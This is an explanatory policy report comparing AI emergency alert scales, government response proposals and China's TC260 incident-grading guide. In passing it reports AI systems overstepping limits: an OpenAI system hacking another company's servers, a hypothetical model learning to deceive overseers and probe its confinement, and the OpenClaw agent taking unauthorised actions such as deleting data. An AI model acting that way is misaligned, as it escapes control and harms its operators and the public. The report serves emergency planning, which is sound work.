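# AI emergency alert levels tied to government actions

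## What is an alert level tied to government actions?

An AI emergency alert level is a step on a short official scale that shows how serious a government judges a present danger from artificial intelligence to be. When the scale is tied to government actions, officials agree beforehand on what they will do at each step, such as calling a meeting, asking a company to take a model out of use, or warning the public. A government can publish the scale or keep it inside the offices that use it. The subject has become topical since July 2026, when, as The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports, OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The British Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announces government work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems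 that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision.

Australia already has an alert scale of this kind for fire danger. The Bureau of Meteorology forecasts a fire danger rating each day, at one of four levels, and each level carries an instruction. The Australian Fire Danger Rating System's *Know The Fire Danger Ratings* lists them: at Moderate, plan and prepare; at High, prepare to act; at Extreme, act now to protect life and property; at Catastrophic, leave the areas at risk. AFAC, the national council of fire and emergency services, tells the public that the rating is "your trigger to act". Because the instructions are set in advance, households don't have to work out what a dangerous day calls for when it arrives.

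### Four scales that people confuse

Governments and AI companies use several other kinds of scale, which are easy to confuse with one another because most have levels or tiers.

A threat level is a judgement of how likely a harmful event is to happen. Britain's terrorism threat level has five steps, from low (an attack is highly unlikely) to critical (an attack is highly likely in the near future). According to MI5's *Threat Levels*, analysts base the judgement on intelligence, which is often fragmentary, and on what they know of terrorists' capabilities, intentions and timing. On this scale "severe" means that an attack is highly likely, not that it would do great harm.

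A severity scale grades an event by the harm it has done or could do. Doctors grade burns this way, by depth, and the grade doesn't depend on what response follows. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, includes a five-level scale of harm in a longer checklist for deciding when an AI incident needs coordination between countries. The Australian fire ratings are closer to severity scales than to threat levels. South Australia's Country Fire Service (CFS) warns in *Australian Fire Danger Ratings* that the rating shows how dangerous a bushfire would be if one started, and does not predict how likely one is.

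A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that commits its developer, or a regulator, to stronger safeguards. Similarly, many countries require a fuller licence to ride a more powerful motorcycle. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, write these thresholds into what they call frontier safety policies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes these policies as pairing pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities with predefined tiers of safety measures. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argues that risk tiers also force people to decide how much risk they will accept. The main difference from an emergency alert is that a model can cross a capability threshold when nothing has gone wrong.

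A response level indicates what responders are doing. The number in an American "three-alarm fire" reflects how many engines and crews the fire department has sent, and only indirectly the size of the blaze. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK central government's crisis manual, sets out three such tiers. Local services handle most emergencies, a lead ministry takes on those that need national help, and the most serious go to the crisis committee COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms).

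Britain separates terrorism threat levels from response levels. ProtectUK's *Threat Levels*, a police guide for businesses and venues, matches the five threat levels to three response levels: normal for low and moderate, heightened for substantial and severe, and exceptional for critical. Site managers also weigh their own vulnerabilities, so a stadium and a warehouse can be at different response levels on the same day. On 30 April 2026, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which sets the national threat level, raised it from substantial to severe. Both fall in the heightened band, so the change did not by itself call for a different response level. The government announced an extra £25 million to protect Jewish communities, but no one had tied this money to the severe level in advance. In the Home Office's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026), the government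 justified it by citing a stabbing in London and a series of arson attacks.

These scales can diverge further in an AI incident. Suppose that a thief copies the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that make up the trained system. Misuse is now much more likely, but no harm has been done yet and the model's capabilities are unchanged, so neither a severity scale that counts harm done nor a capability threshold would register the theft. A government that based its alert levels on harm alone would still be at its lowest level. The response level would reflect only what the responsible ministry had done so far. Gomez and Machado treat weight theft as a case for immediate escalation, because the developer who notices it is unlikely to see the harm that follows, and a rule that waits for confirmed harm may trigger action after the chance to intervene has passed.

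### The parts of a working scheme

A scale of dangers becomes a working scheme once it specifies what triggers each level, who declares it, which predefined actions follow, when they are due, and how the alert ends.

The trigger is the evidence or event that changes the alert level. Gomez and Machado want some triggers to apply before anyone has confirmed harm, and they count certain near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) as grounds for an alert. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, worries more that officials will use emergency powers too readily. Its paper *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* calls for objective, verifiable findings and would not accept a laboratory's internal warning without independent scrutiny. The two positions are partly compatible, because investigators can verify that a model's weights have left a company's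 servers before anyone is harmed. They still conflict over timing, because independent scrutiny takes a while and Gomez and Machado single out these triggers for their short window for intervention.

Someone then has to declare the level. The terrorism analysts set theirs independently of ministers, which partly protects their judgement from political convenience. By contrast, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister's office on whether to convene COBR. An AI scheme needs technical judgement at its lowest levels and legal authority at its highest, so the same person may not be suited to declaring every level.

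Predefined actions are measures that officials have agreed to take, or to take by default, when somebody declares a given level. They can be routine. In the crisis model of GCS, the British government's communications service, a "serious" crisis means that COBR and small groups of ministers meet, the prime minister's communications director gives strategic direction, and staff produce a playbook, a core narrative and polling.

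An instruction such as "convene officials" needs a deadline, or it could be carried out days later. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require an AI provider to notify a government agency within 24 hours of an incident's discovery, so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment if needed.

The stand-down, which lowers the level and ends its measures, is the part planners can most easily neglect. British terrorism threat levels have no expiry date, although MI5 reviews them regularly. That is tolerable for a scale that compels nobody, but much less so for one that shuts down a company's product. The Cato Institute points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature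 extends them. Both limits came after governors had used the powers. However, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that if responders relax containment before they have eliminated the threat, they are back where they began. A stand-down rule therefore needs both a time limit and a test of whether the danger has passed.

### A four-level illustration

The scale below is an invented example, for illustration only.

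| Level | Predefined actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Officials carry out routine monitoring. |
| 2 | Officials convene within 24 hours and ask the developer for information. |
| 3 | The government asks the developer to suspend or restrict the model, and tells the operators of critical services. |
| 4 | The government orders suspension where the law allows, and warns the public. |

Suspension here means taking a model out of use for a time. The government moves from asking at level 3 to ordering at level 4, but it can give orders only "where the law allows". In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, argued that the British government lacked clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the "kill switch" that he and other peers wanted, saying that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere,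 according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). If Clement-Jones is right about the law, a British level 4 might for now amount to little more than the public warning.

The table is also incomplete. Only level 2 has a deadline, and none of the levels yet has rules for what triggers it, who declares it or how it ends.

### How tightly a level binds officials

Two governments could adopt that same table but differ in coupling, which is how tightly a level binds officials to its actions. At level 3, for example, the government asks a developer to suspend a model. Under mandatory coupling, the request goes out as soon as somebody declares level 3, and no minister can block it. Under presumed coupling, it goes out unless a named official overrides it, preferably in writing and with reasons. Under advisory coupling, the request is one option that officials should consider.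 Without coupling, level 3 only describes the danger, and any request to the developer is a separate decision.

The same scale can be tied to action differently for different people. MI5 tells the public that threat levels in themselves require no specific response from them. For the manager of a shopping centre, the link is advisory, and ProtectUK lists security measures that managers may wish to consider if the level rises to critical. The link is also loose in the Amber Book, whose thresholds for moving between tiers are "indicative" and whose arrangements the UK government describes as "not prescriptive".

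Gruetzemacher would make the link between alert levels and government actions depend on the kind of emergency. He writes about catastrophic forms of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot reliably stop it. For accidental cases, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can oversee them, he proposes circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops that engineers install beforehand, modelled on trading halts in stock markets and emergency shutdowns in nuclear reactors. When a system is working against human control, he prefers a planned series of steps that officials authorise deliberately, because an intelligent adversary adapts to whatever responders do.

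Tight coupling prevents officials from delaying action once the alert level is raised, but it can also discourage them from raising it. An official who knows that declaring level 4 will automatically shut down a model used by hospitals has a strong reason to stay at level 3. The pressure to avoid a shutdown then affects the assessment of danger, where outsiders will find it harder to detect. Presumed coupling is probably the better default for a measure like the level 3 request, because anyone who wants to do nothing must explain why, and officials can still decline to act on a false alarm.

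### Why agree on the actions beforehand?

The usual argument for tying alert levels to government actions is speed. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, argues that in an AI crisis, off-the-shelf options let states act quickly, and that red lines agreed in advance can activate those options. The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments normally prepare for. *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, published by MeriTalk, reports that participants at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. Prior agreement saves the hours officials would otherwise spend working out what to do. But it doesn't help them notice the incident, and a promise to convene within 24 hours is still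 too slow if the damage takes minutes.

A scale also gives people a shared vocabulary, which AI policy has lacked. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments had no common framework for analysing loss-of-control risks, and that there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that in October 2026 NIST and two American security agencies published definitions of a near miss and a control incident. A control incident is, roughly, one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and in doing so compromises the limits its operator has set. Neither definition includes severity levels, but a ministry and a developer who both use them can at least agree on whether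 an incident or near miss has occurred.

Accountability is a plainer benefit. Once a government has written down that officials convene within 24 hours, a legislator can ask whether they did.

Agreeing on actions beforehand should also leave governments less to improvise. The White House improvised in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its models. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, but it did not put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so until a few days later (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Under a scheme with levels, that process would have been part of level 1.

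The main objection to tying government actions to alert levels is that the next emergency may not match any level. Officials could then lose time arguing over which level applies, or pick the closest one and carry out measures designed for a different danger.

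## What AI alert levels have been proposed?

Outside China, hardly anyone has written a complete alert scale for AI, and as of December 2026 no other government appears to have published an AI alert level. Researchers and think tanks have proposed many of the parts, including emergency warnings to the president, deadlines for reporting incidents, lists of containment measures and scales for grading harm. Most have not combined them into a ranked set of levels with an action at each. The most complete such scheme comes from a nonprofit concerned with human extinction and is not binding on any government.

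### An early scale: the Lifeboat Foundation's Threat Conditions

The Lifeboat Foundation promotes ways for humanity to survive risks that could wipe it out. Its *Global Existential Threat Advisory System (GETAS)* is a colour-coded scale that Philippe Van Nedervelde adapted from government documents. The foundation calls the levels "Threat Conditions" and the steps that go with them "Protective Measures". It says there are five conditions but describes six: low, guarded, elevated, high, severe and emergency.

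The foundation's executive director sets the condition after consulting its scientific advisory board. They consider whether information about a threat is credible, whether other evidence corroborates it, how specific or imminent the danger is, and how grave the consequences could be. Under the rules, they weigh these factors by judgement rather than calculation. The resulting level is hard to interpret because it combines probability with gravity. A remote chance of extinction and a strong chance of a regional disaster could both be rated "elevated", though they require different preparations. Unlike the other levels, the emergency condition applies only once a catastrophe is happening.

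Each condition adds Protective Measures to those of the conditions below it. At low, staff train and rehearse. At guarded, they check their communications with command posts and give the public any information that would help people act. At high, they coordinate with police and armed forces and consider cancelling public events. At severe, they also close public facilities and restrict transport. In an emergency, the foundation seals its bunkers and launches evacuees into space.

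Declaring a condition obliges the foundation's departments to carry out suitable measures, but the published lists are only suggestions, and each department head writes a more specific plan. The system is voluntary for governments. It includes a basic form of stand-down, in which the director reviews the condition at regular intervals, and the foundation does not intend most measures at the severe level to last long.

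The scale's text doesn't mention AI, but a companion list of existential risks, which the Lifeboat Foundation last updated in January 2007, gives a 6% chance of "Mankind-unfriendly AI" within 25 years. That is slightly above its figure for a malicious nanotechnology disaster. The scale is undated, but the foundation was using it by 2015. According to Science Times' *Lifeboat Foundation Reacts to NATO And Russian Conflict* (2022), the foundation changed the level in February 2022 because of the war in Ukraine, and had last changed it on 19 January 2015. The level therefore stayed the same through seven years of AI research, and a global level that doesn't change for that long gives officials little to act on. The director can set a separate condition for a single industry, so AI could in principle have had its own level.

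### Proposals with a single alarm

Proposals written for governments tend to have one alarm in place of several levels. They differ mainly in who raises it.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes enlarging the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests advanced models. CAISI's director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks. In an emergency, the director could place a threat assessment in the president's daily intelligence briefing, contact the national security adviser directly, call emergency sessions of the National Security Council's committees, and issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through the council's emergency channels.

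The council has one committee for deputies and another for cabinet-level principals, so these powers could be ranked from a paragraph in the morning briefing to a meeting of cabinet secretaries, but the memo does not rank them. It proposes one grade of warning, for severe threats to national security, and does not specify what evidence would justify it. The warning is also only loosely tied to government action. The director may call a meeting but does not have to, and those who attend are not committed to any particular measure. Funding would be another obstacle, since the enlarged office would cost between $67 million and $155 million a year and CAISI had $10 million in mid-2025.

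A second American proposal, *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), would require the company to raise the alarm by notifying a government agency of an incident within 24 hours. Ortega models the regime on American practice in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. Before releasing a frontier model, the provider would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that argument.

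Suppose a provider has claimed that its model cannot help a technically able user who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. A researcher then gets the model to give such help. This weakens the claim, and the provider must report the problem within 24 hours of discovering it, even though no attack has occurred. The agency coordinates emergency containment if it considers this appropriate. It can later examine the model to find the cause and require all relevant providers to improve their safeguards.

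Ortega's definition covers near misses without listing them in advance, but the provider writes the claims, so few events would count as incidents under a thin national security case. The regime covers publicly released models, so it might not cover an escape from a developer's own testing environment, like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, though Ortega notes that the same method could extend to models in internal use. The definition also doesn't distinguish a claim that weakens slightly from one that collapses, and a set of levels would help with that.

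Chatham House (2026) proposes that governments prepare contingency powers that activate automatically when triggers they have defined beforehand are met. Examples include powers to obtain data quickly, temporarily restrict operations and open international channels for sharing intelligence. Chatham House would also give AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models, formal duties in a crisis instead of a purely advisory role.

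"Automatically" here means only that the trigger makes the powers available; somebody still has to use them. Chatham House concedes that the use of agreements drafted before a crisis would depend on political will at the time, and the same is probably true of emergency powers. It also wants judicial limits and strict transparency to keep the powers under democratic control. The triggers are not yet fully defined. Chatham House gives the example of a red line on AI-enabled biological weapons design, which would activate a protocol for reporting the threat, but does not say what evidence would show that someone had crossed the line. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* finds the same gap in the emergency shutdown proposals that California and members of Congress put forward in November 2026.

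With a single alarm, officials cannot waste time arguing about which level applies, as they could with a scale. But a single alarm leaves them no modest response to uncertain evidence. If the only alarm brings cabinet secretaries to the White House, an adviser who is 30% sure of a threat may well keep quiet. A lower level, at which officials only ask the developer for information, makes it easier to speak up early.

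### Emergency plans without levels

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) helps to show why early, modest steps matter. It considers three scenarios: a system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, it examines how the US federal government could detect and respond to the threat, and where it was unprepared.

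In the loss-of-control scenario, the warning signs accumulate. By preliminary estimates, a new model speeds up its developer's research tenfold. Tests suggest that it will soon be able to deceive its overseers reliably and that it can find new weaknesses in the software that confines it. The developer isn't sure that its safeguards are good enough, but uses the model internally because it fears that a less cautious competitor would otherwise overtake it. Some employees are alarmed and don't know whom in government to call. No single moment is obviously the start of the emergency, and an official with only one alert level could find a reason to wait at every stage.

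Many of Wasil and colleagues' recommendations are meant to ensure that the government hears about such a case. They want regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with trained experts, auditors inside the companies, and an emergency unit that forecasts dangerous capabilities and alerts national security advisers. They also want written response plans for particular scenarios. They suggest that the government identify "red-lines" or "triggers" for activating these plans, but don't define any themselves.

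A year later, Somani and colleagues found that the thresholds were still missing and that AI companies' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation. They recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments agree on a definition of loss of control, set criteria for detecting it and consider making incident reporting compulsory. If each developer writes its own protocol, one could treat a behaviour as a routine fault while another treats the same behaviour as an emergency. A common government scale would prevent this if the companies used it in their protocols.

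The clearest list of government options comes from *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, published in Open Forum by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian charity Good Ancestors. They suggest that, depending on the incident, the government might restrict access to a model, change its settings, pause an AI service or return it to an earlier version, isolate the affected systems, or work with the companies that supply computing power. They want officials to decide in advance who can authorise each measure, and to understand what else would stop working if they restricted an AI system that essential services use.

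Grundy and Sadler define an AI crisis as a threat to public safety or national security that involves a frontier AI system. Officials can use that definition to decide when to open the plan, but not which measure to choose. The list of measures is in no order, and mild ones, such as changing a setting, appear alongside drastic ones, such as pausing a service. With a scale, officials could by default use the mild measures at low levels and keep the drastic ones for high levels.

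Australia already has crisis arrangements for cyber incidents, and its National AI Plan commits it to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. Grundy and Sadler doubt that the cyber arrangements would suit AI incidents. Australian rules define a cyber incident by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. If a chatbot guides someone through making a biological weapon, every computer involved may be working normally. Using the cyber plan would then involve the wrong people and give them the wrong instructions.

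The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also favours readiness over fixed steps. Its *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) warns against both building policies only on speculative fears and waiting for threats to materialise. It recommends contingency plans for AI risk scenarios, joint exercises with companies, updated playbooks at the US cybersecurity agency and a formal review after each incident. One recommendation does have two stages. Developers would share information voluntarily for now, while officials prepared a plan to make both information sharing and testing for dangerous capabilities compulsory if voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. CNAS's summary does not include a method for deciding whether they were inadequate.

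### Scales without government actions

In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Truby calls for governments to agree on common triggers and a basic severity scale, so that officials know when to escalate a routine incident to an international alert. He defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders and exceeds any single country's capacity to cope. AI only has to be a credible suspected cause, because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage and proof might never come. This is a much lower standard than the Cato Institute's, which requires objective, verifiable findings.

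Under Truby's plan, a global coordinator within the United Nations system would convene experts quickly. Governments would have an agreed list of measures, such as slowing high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control. They could also send authenticated messages by radio if the internet were unreliable. Truby calls for a scale but does not define one, so his measures are not tied to specific levels.

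*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sets out a scale with three degrees of loss of control. It places scenarios on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm). Persistence is useful for designing alerts because it affects what response is needed. If operators can still stop a system in minutes, a telephone call to the developer may be enough, while the same harm from a system that nobody can stop calls for outside help. The three degrees help policymakers picture the range of threats, but none of them requires anyone to act. Gomez and Machado come closer to a decision rule by sorting incidents into those to escalate, those that merit an alert and those to discard.

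*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would have standards officials, national laboratories, and security and health agencies set AI hazard levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would require developers to adopt particular safeguards. They are modeled on the US Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and on laboratory biosafety levels. A hazard level is therefore a capability threshold that the government sets, not an emergency alert. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* suggests that the tiers in companies' own safety policies could help China fill out its emergency system.

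Some AI scientists have urged governments to adopt policies that automatically impose strict requirements when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax them if progress slows, according to SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control*. Unlike most of the proposals, this one includes a way to end the measures. However, it covers the rules developers follow as the technology advances, not what officials should do in the first hours of a crisis.

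If an AI emergency took the form of a cyberattack on the United States, officials could grade it on an existing scale. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes six levels, from zero, or "white", for an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to five, or "black", for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. The black level received news coverage in November 2026, after a series of cyber incidents and technology failures disrupted flights and banking. The scale appears in a draft update of the national cyber response plan, under which the FBI would lead efforts to investigate and counter a major attack and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would give technical help to the organisations affected. Grundy and Sadler's point about Australia also applies to the US scale, which would be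 little use if a model helped somebody make a weapon without breaching any computer.

### What governments had announced by December 2026

The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was proposing a process for the two countries to notify each other if something went wrong with AI. The report does not mention alert levels, though they could make such a process more useful by showing each country how seriously the other took an event.

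In October 2026 the British government was still only considering a system for reporting AI incidents and near misses, according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026). California, New York and the European Union already require companies to report AI incidents. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, objects that "reporting is not response" and that the US federal government has no plan for what to do when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

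The US government also publicly assessed the danger without using an alert level. On 2 December 2026, it urged industries such as energy, finance and health care to strengthen their digital systems against AI-enabled threats, and said that advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) reports the statement. It would have fitted a low or middling alert level. Without one, the manager of a power company could read the advice but couldn't tell whether the government was more worried than a month earlier.

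The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force may produce a fuller American plan. According to Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, it has 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role in AI should be, so its recommendations should arrive early in 2027. Its remit reportedly includes how companies report AI incidents and how the government responds to them.

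### How the proposals compare

The table lists the main proposals, with a cell left empty where a proposal doesn't cover that item. Of these, only the Lifeboat Foundation's has several levels with emergency measures for each.

| Proposal | Levels or outcomes | Trigger | Action that follows | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeboat Foundation | Six Threat Conditions | The director's judgement of probability and gravity | Protective Measures, from training to evacuation | Mandatory inside the foundation; advisory for governments |
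| Federation of American Scientists | One warning | A severe threat to national security | The director briefs the president and can convene National Security Council committees | Advisory |
| Ortega | Incident or no incident | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case | Notice within 24 hours, containment if appropriate, then required improvements | Mandatory for notice and improvements; discretionary for containment |
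| Chatham House | Trigger met or not | Red lines and conditions that governments define beforehand | Emergency powers become available | Automatic activation; use probably discretionary |
| Wasil and colleagues | | Red lines that the government has yet to identify | Response plans for each scenario | |
| Somani and colleagues | | | Developers follow escalation protocols and contain the system | |
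| Open Forum's Australian crisis plan | | A frontier AI system is involved in a threat to public safety or national security | A choice of measures, such as restricting access or pausing a service | |
| CNAS | | | Contingency plans and incident playbooks | |
| Truby | Routine incident or international alert | Risk of severe cross-border harm beyond one country's capacity | A coordinator convenes experts; governments can slow AI services or use manual control | |
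| *The Loss of Control Playbook* | Three degrees | Severity and persistence | | |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Hazard levels, for agencies to set | How dangerous the model is | Developers adopt the safeguards for that level | Mandatory for developers |

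## How does China grade AI incidents?

China grades security incidents at generative AI services, such as public chatbots and image generators, on a four-level scale. The scale comes from an emergency guide by TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 issued the guide on 15 September 2025, according to China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025), and published it a week later. The grades measure an incident's severity and are not public signals of how worried the government is. Most of the actions attached to them fall to the company that runs the service. China's graded system of government warnings and responses belongs to an older plan that covers all types of cybersecurity incidents.

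### The four grades

Before grading an incident, the company decides what kind it is. The guide has ten categories, as MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports. TC260 took them from a 2023 national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. They are malware, network attacks, data security, harmful content, equipment failures, operating violations, security weaknesses, abnormal behaviour, events outside anyone's control, and everything else. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI, concentrates on three: harmful or illegal content, such as a chatbot sharing hacking techniques; leaked, altered or poisoned data; and attacks on the service itself, such as tampering with the model.

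The grade depends on how important the affected services and data are, how much business the company loses, and how much harm society suffers. Level 1 is the worst. The table takes its grade names from the draft that TC260 released for two weeks of comment in December 2024, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. The examples come from AI Safety in China, which gives them only for the top two grades, and the reporting rule comes from Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

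| Grade | Example | Report to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, particularly severe | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security | Immediate |
| Level 2, severe | A mass leak of sensitive personal data | Immediate |
| Level 3, moderate | | Immediate |
| Level 4, general | | Routine |

Because the first criterion is importance, a company could grade the theft of a powerful model's weights highly before anyone had misused them.

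English-language accounts of the guide give no numerical thresholds for its grades, but Chinese officials have drafted some for ordinary cybersecurity incidents. *网络安全事件分级指南*, a grading guide that appears to be a draft from December 2023, lists conditions, any one of which would normally make an incident particularly severe. They include a complete failure of critical infrastructure for six hours, a leak of more than 100 million people's personal information, and direct losses of 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

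Numbers like these help different officials give an incident the same grade, but some of them would fit AI badly. The draft counts harmful content as particularly severe if, for example, people share it 100,000 times or view it a million times, but this applies only when someone has attacked and altered an important website or platform. If a chatbot produced the same content without an attack, officials would have to rely on a general clause about very serious threats to national security or public order.

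### What companies do in each phase

The guide divides the work into four phases: preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review. During preparation, the company sets up an incident response team, trains its staff, holds drills, and writes emergency measures for each category and grade of incident. During monitoring, it watches the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, along with traffic on its systems, and uses automatic alerts for anything unusual.

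Suppose a chatbot starts showing users passages from other people's medical conversations. An alert reaches the response team, which investigates and grades the leak Level 2 because it exposes many people's sensitive data. The company tells regulators immediately, suspends the service, and may have to retrain the model. It tests the service before reopening it, and afterwards audits its handling of the leak and updates its manuals. The test before reopening serves as a simple stand-down rule, which most of the American and British proposals lack.

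Each company writes its own response measures for each grade, so two companies could handle a Level 2 incident quite differently. Somani and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. The common grades should at least make reports to regulators easier to compare.

The government's actions are less clear. MLex reports that the guide includes measures for government agencies, and Digital Policy Alert says it applies to the departments responsible for incident response. But neither source lists separate government actions for each grade, and AI Safety in China says the guide focuses on service providers.

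The guide also barely covers the most serious dangers. According to AI Safety in China, it briefly mentions AI-driven cyberattacks but not loss of control or other dangerous kinds of misuse. TC260 is aware of these risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that "prevent loss of control" became a principle in the committee's separate AI Safety Governance Framework, which was updated in the same month. A company whose AI agent copied itself onto outside computers could perhaps call this a network attack or abnormal behaviour, but the guide would give it little help in choosing a grade.

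### The government's emergency plans

The four phases come from China's general system for handling disasters. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Officials have used this sequence for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents, and TC260 adapted it for AI companies.

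China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 added "artificial intelligence security" to the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes as destructive as a major natural disaster. The list is weak evidence for this, because it shows that AI belongs in the emergency system but not how bad an event the planners had in mind. Zhang and colleagues themselves find that China's existing AI rules mainly address harmful content and security problems.

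The 2017 National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Response Plan contains China's best-developed graded system of government action. It has four grades of incident, each with a warning colour (blue, yellow, orange or red) and a response level (from IV up to I).

Suppose officials learn of a planned cyberattack that could cut off power in several provinces. The emergency office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issues a red warning, the highest grade. No province or ministry can issue one by itself. The office calls in experts and prepares countermeasures. The provinces and ministries concerned staff their emergency centres around the clock, and technical teams stand by with their equipment.

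If the attack succeeds and the damage reaches the top grade, officials start a Level I response. They set up a national headquarters to take command, and the affected provinces and ministries report to it on how far the damage has spread and what they are doing about it. The response ends when the emergency office recommends ending it and the headquarters approves. Investigators then normally have 30 days to finish a report on what caused the incident and who was responsible.

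The warning comes before the response, so officials can prepare before anything has gone wrong. Officials take the response level directly from the incident's grade, which puts the pressure on whoever assigns the grade. Under the stand-down rule, a particular body uses its own judgement to decide when to end the response.

Other Chinese plans use the same four grades. For example, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's trial plan for data-security incidents (*工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*) grades incidents by how far their effects reach and how much harm they do. Officials therefore already have a rough idea of what a "severe" AI incident means.

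The cybersecurity plan would probably cover an AI system that attacked a power grid, whether or not a person had directed it. The plan does not cover a chatbot that helps somebody make a biological weapon, a gap that Grundy and Sadler also found in Australia's cyber arrangements.

### What is binding, and whether anyone has used the scale

The TC260 guide is advisory. It belongs to a series of practice guides, which a later draft in the series, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), describes in its preface as technical documents that spread knowledge of cybersecurity rules and offer practical advice. AI Safety in China writes that the guide requires companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, but a company that failed to do so would face a legal penalty only if it had broken some other rule.

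The guide is meant to help companies follow the binding *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government agencies issued in July 2023. Under the measures, a company whose public AI service could shape opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment before release.

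A national standard, in effect since November 2025, falls somewhere between the two. It is officially only "recommended", and under it companies plan for security emergencies and set up ways to respond quickly. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published a translation titled *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, questions how far its stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely. Zhang and colleagues treat the standard as a requirement companies must meet before offering a model to the public. If so, companies that want approval have good reason to follow it.

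Zhang and colleagues don't mention any AI incident that a company or official has graded under the guide. The nearest case they describe is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. In February, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published a warning that misleading instructions, faulty settings or a malicious takeover could cause the agent to take unauthorised actions. In March, the national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and an industry alliance advised organisations to monitor the agent for abnormal behaviour and shut down anything risky.

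Officials thus warned the public and restricted a product within weeks, apparently without using a grade. That is some evidence that China can act quickly on AI without the scale. It may also show a gap in the guide, which TC260 wrote for companies that run AI services. When people run an open-source agent on their own computers, there may be no service provider to assess the incident, report it or suspend anything.

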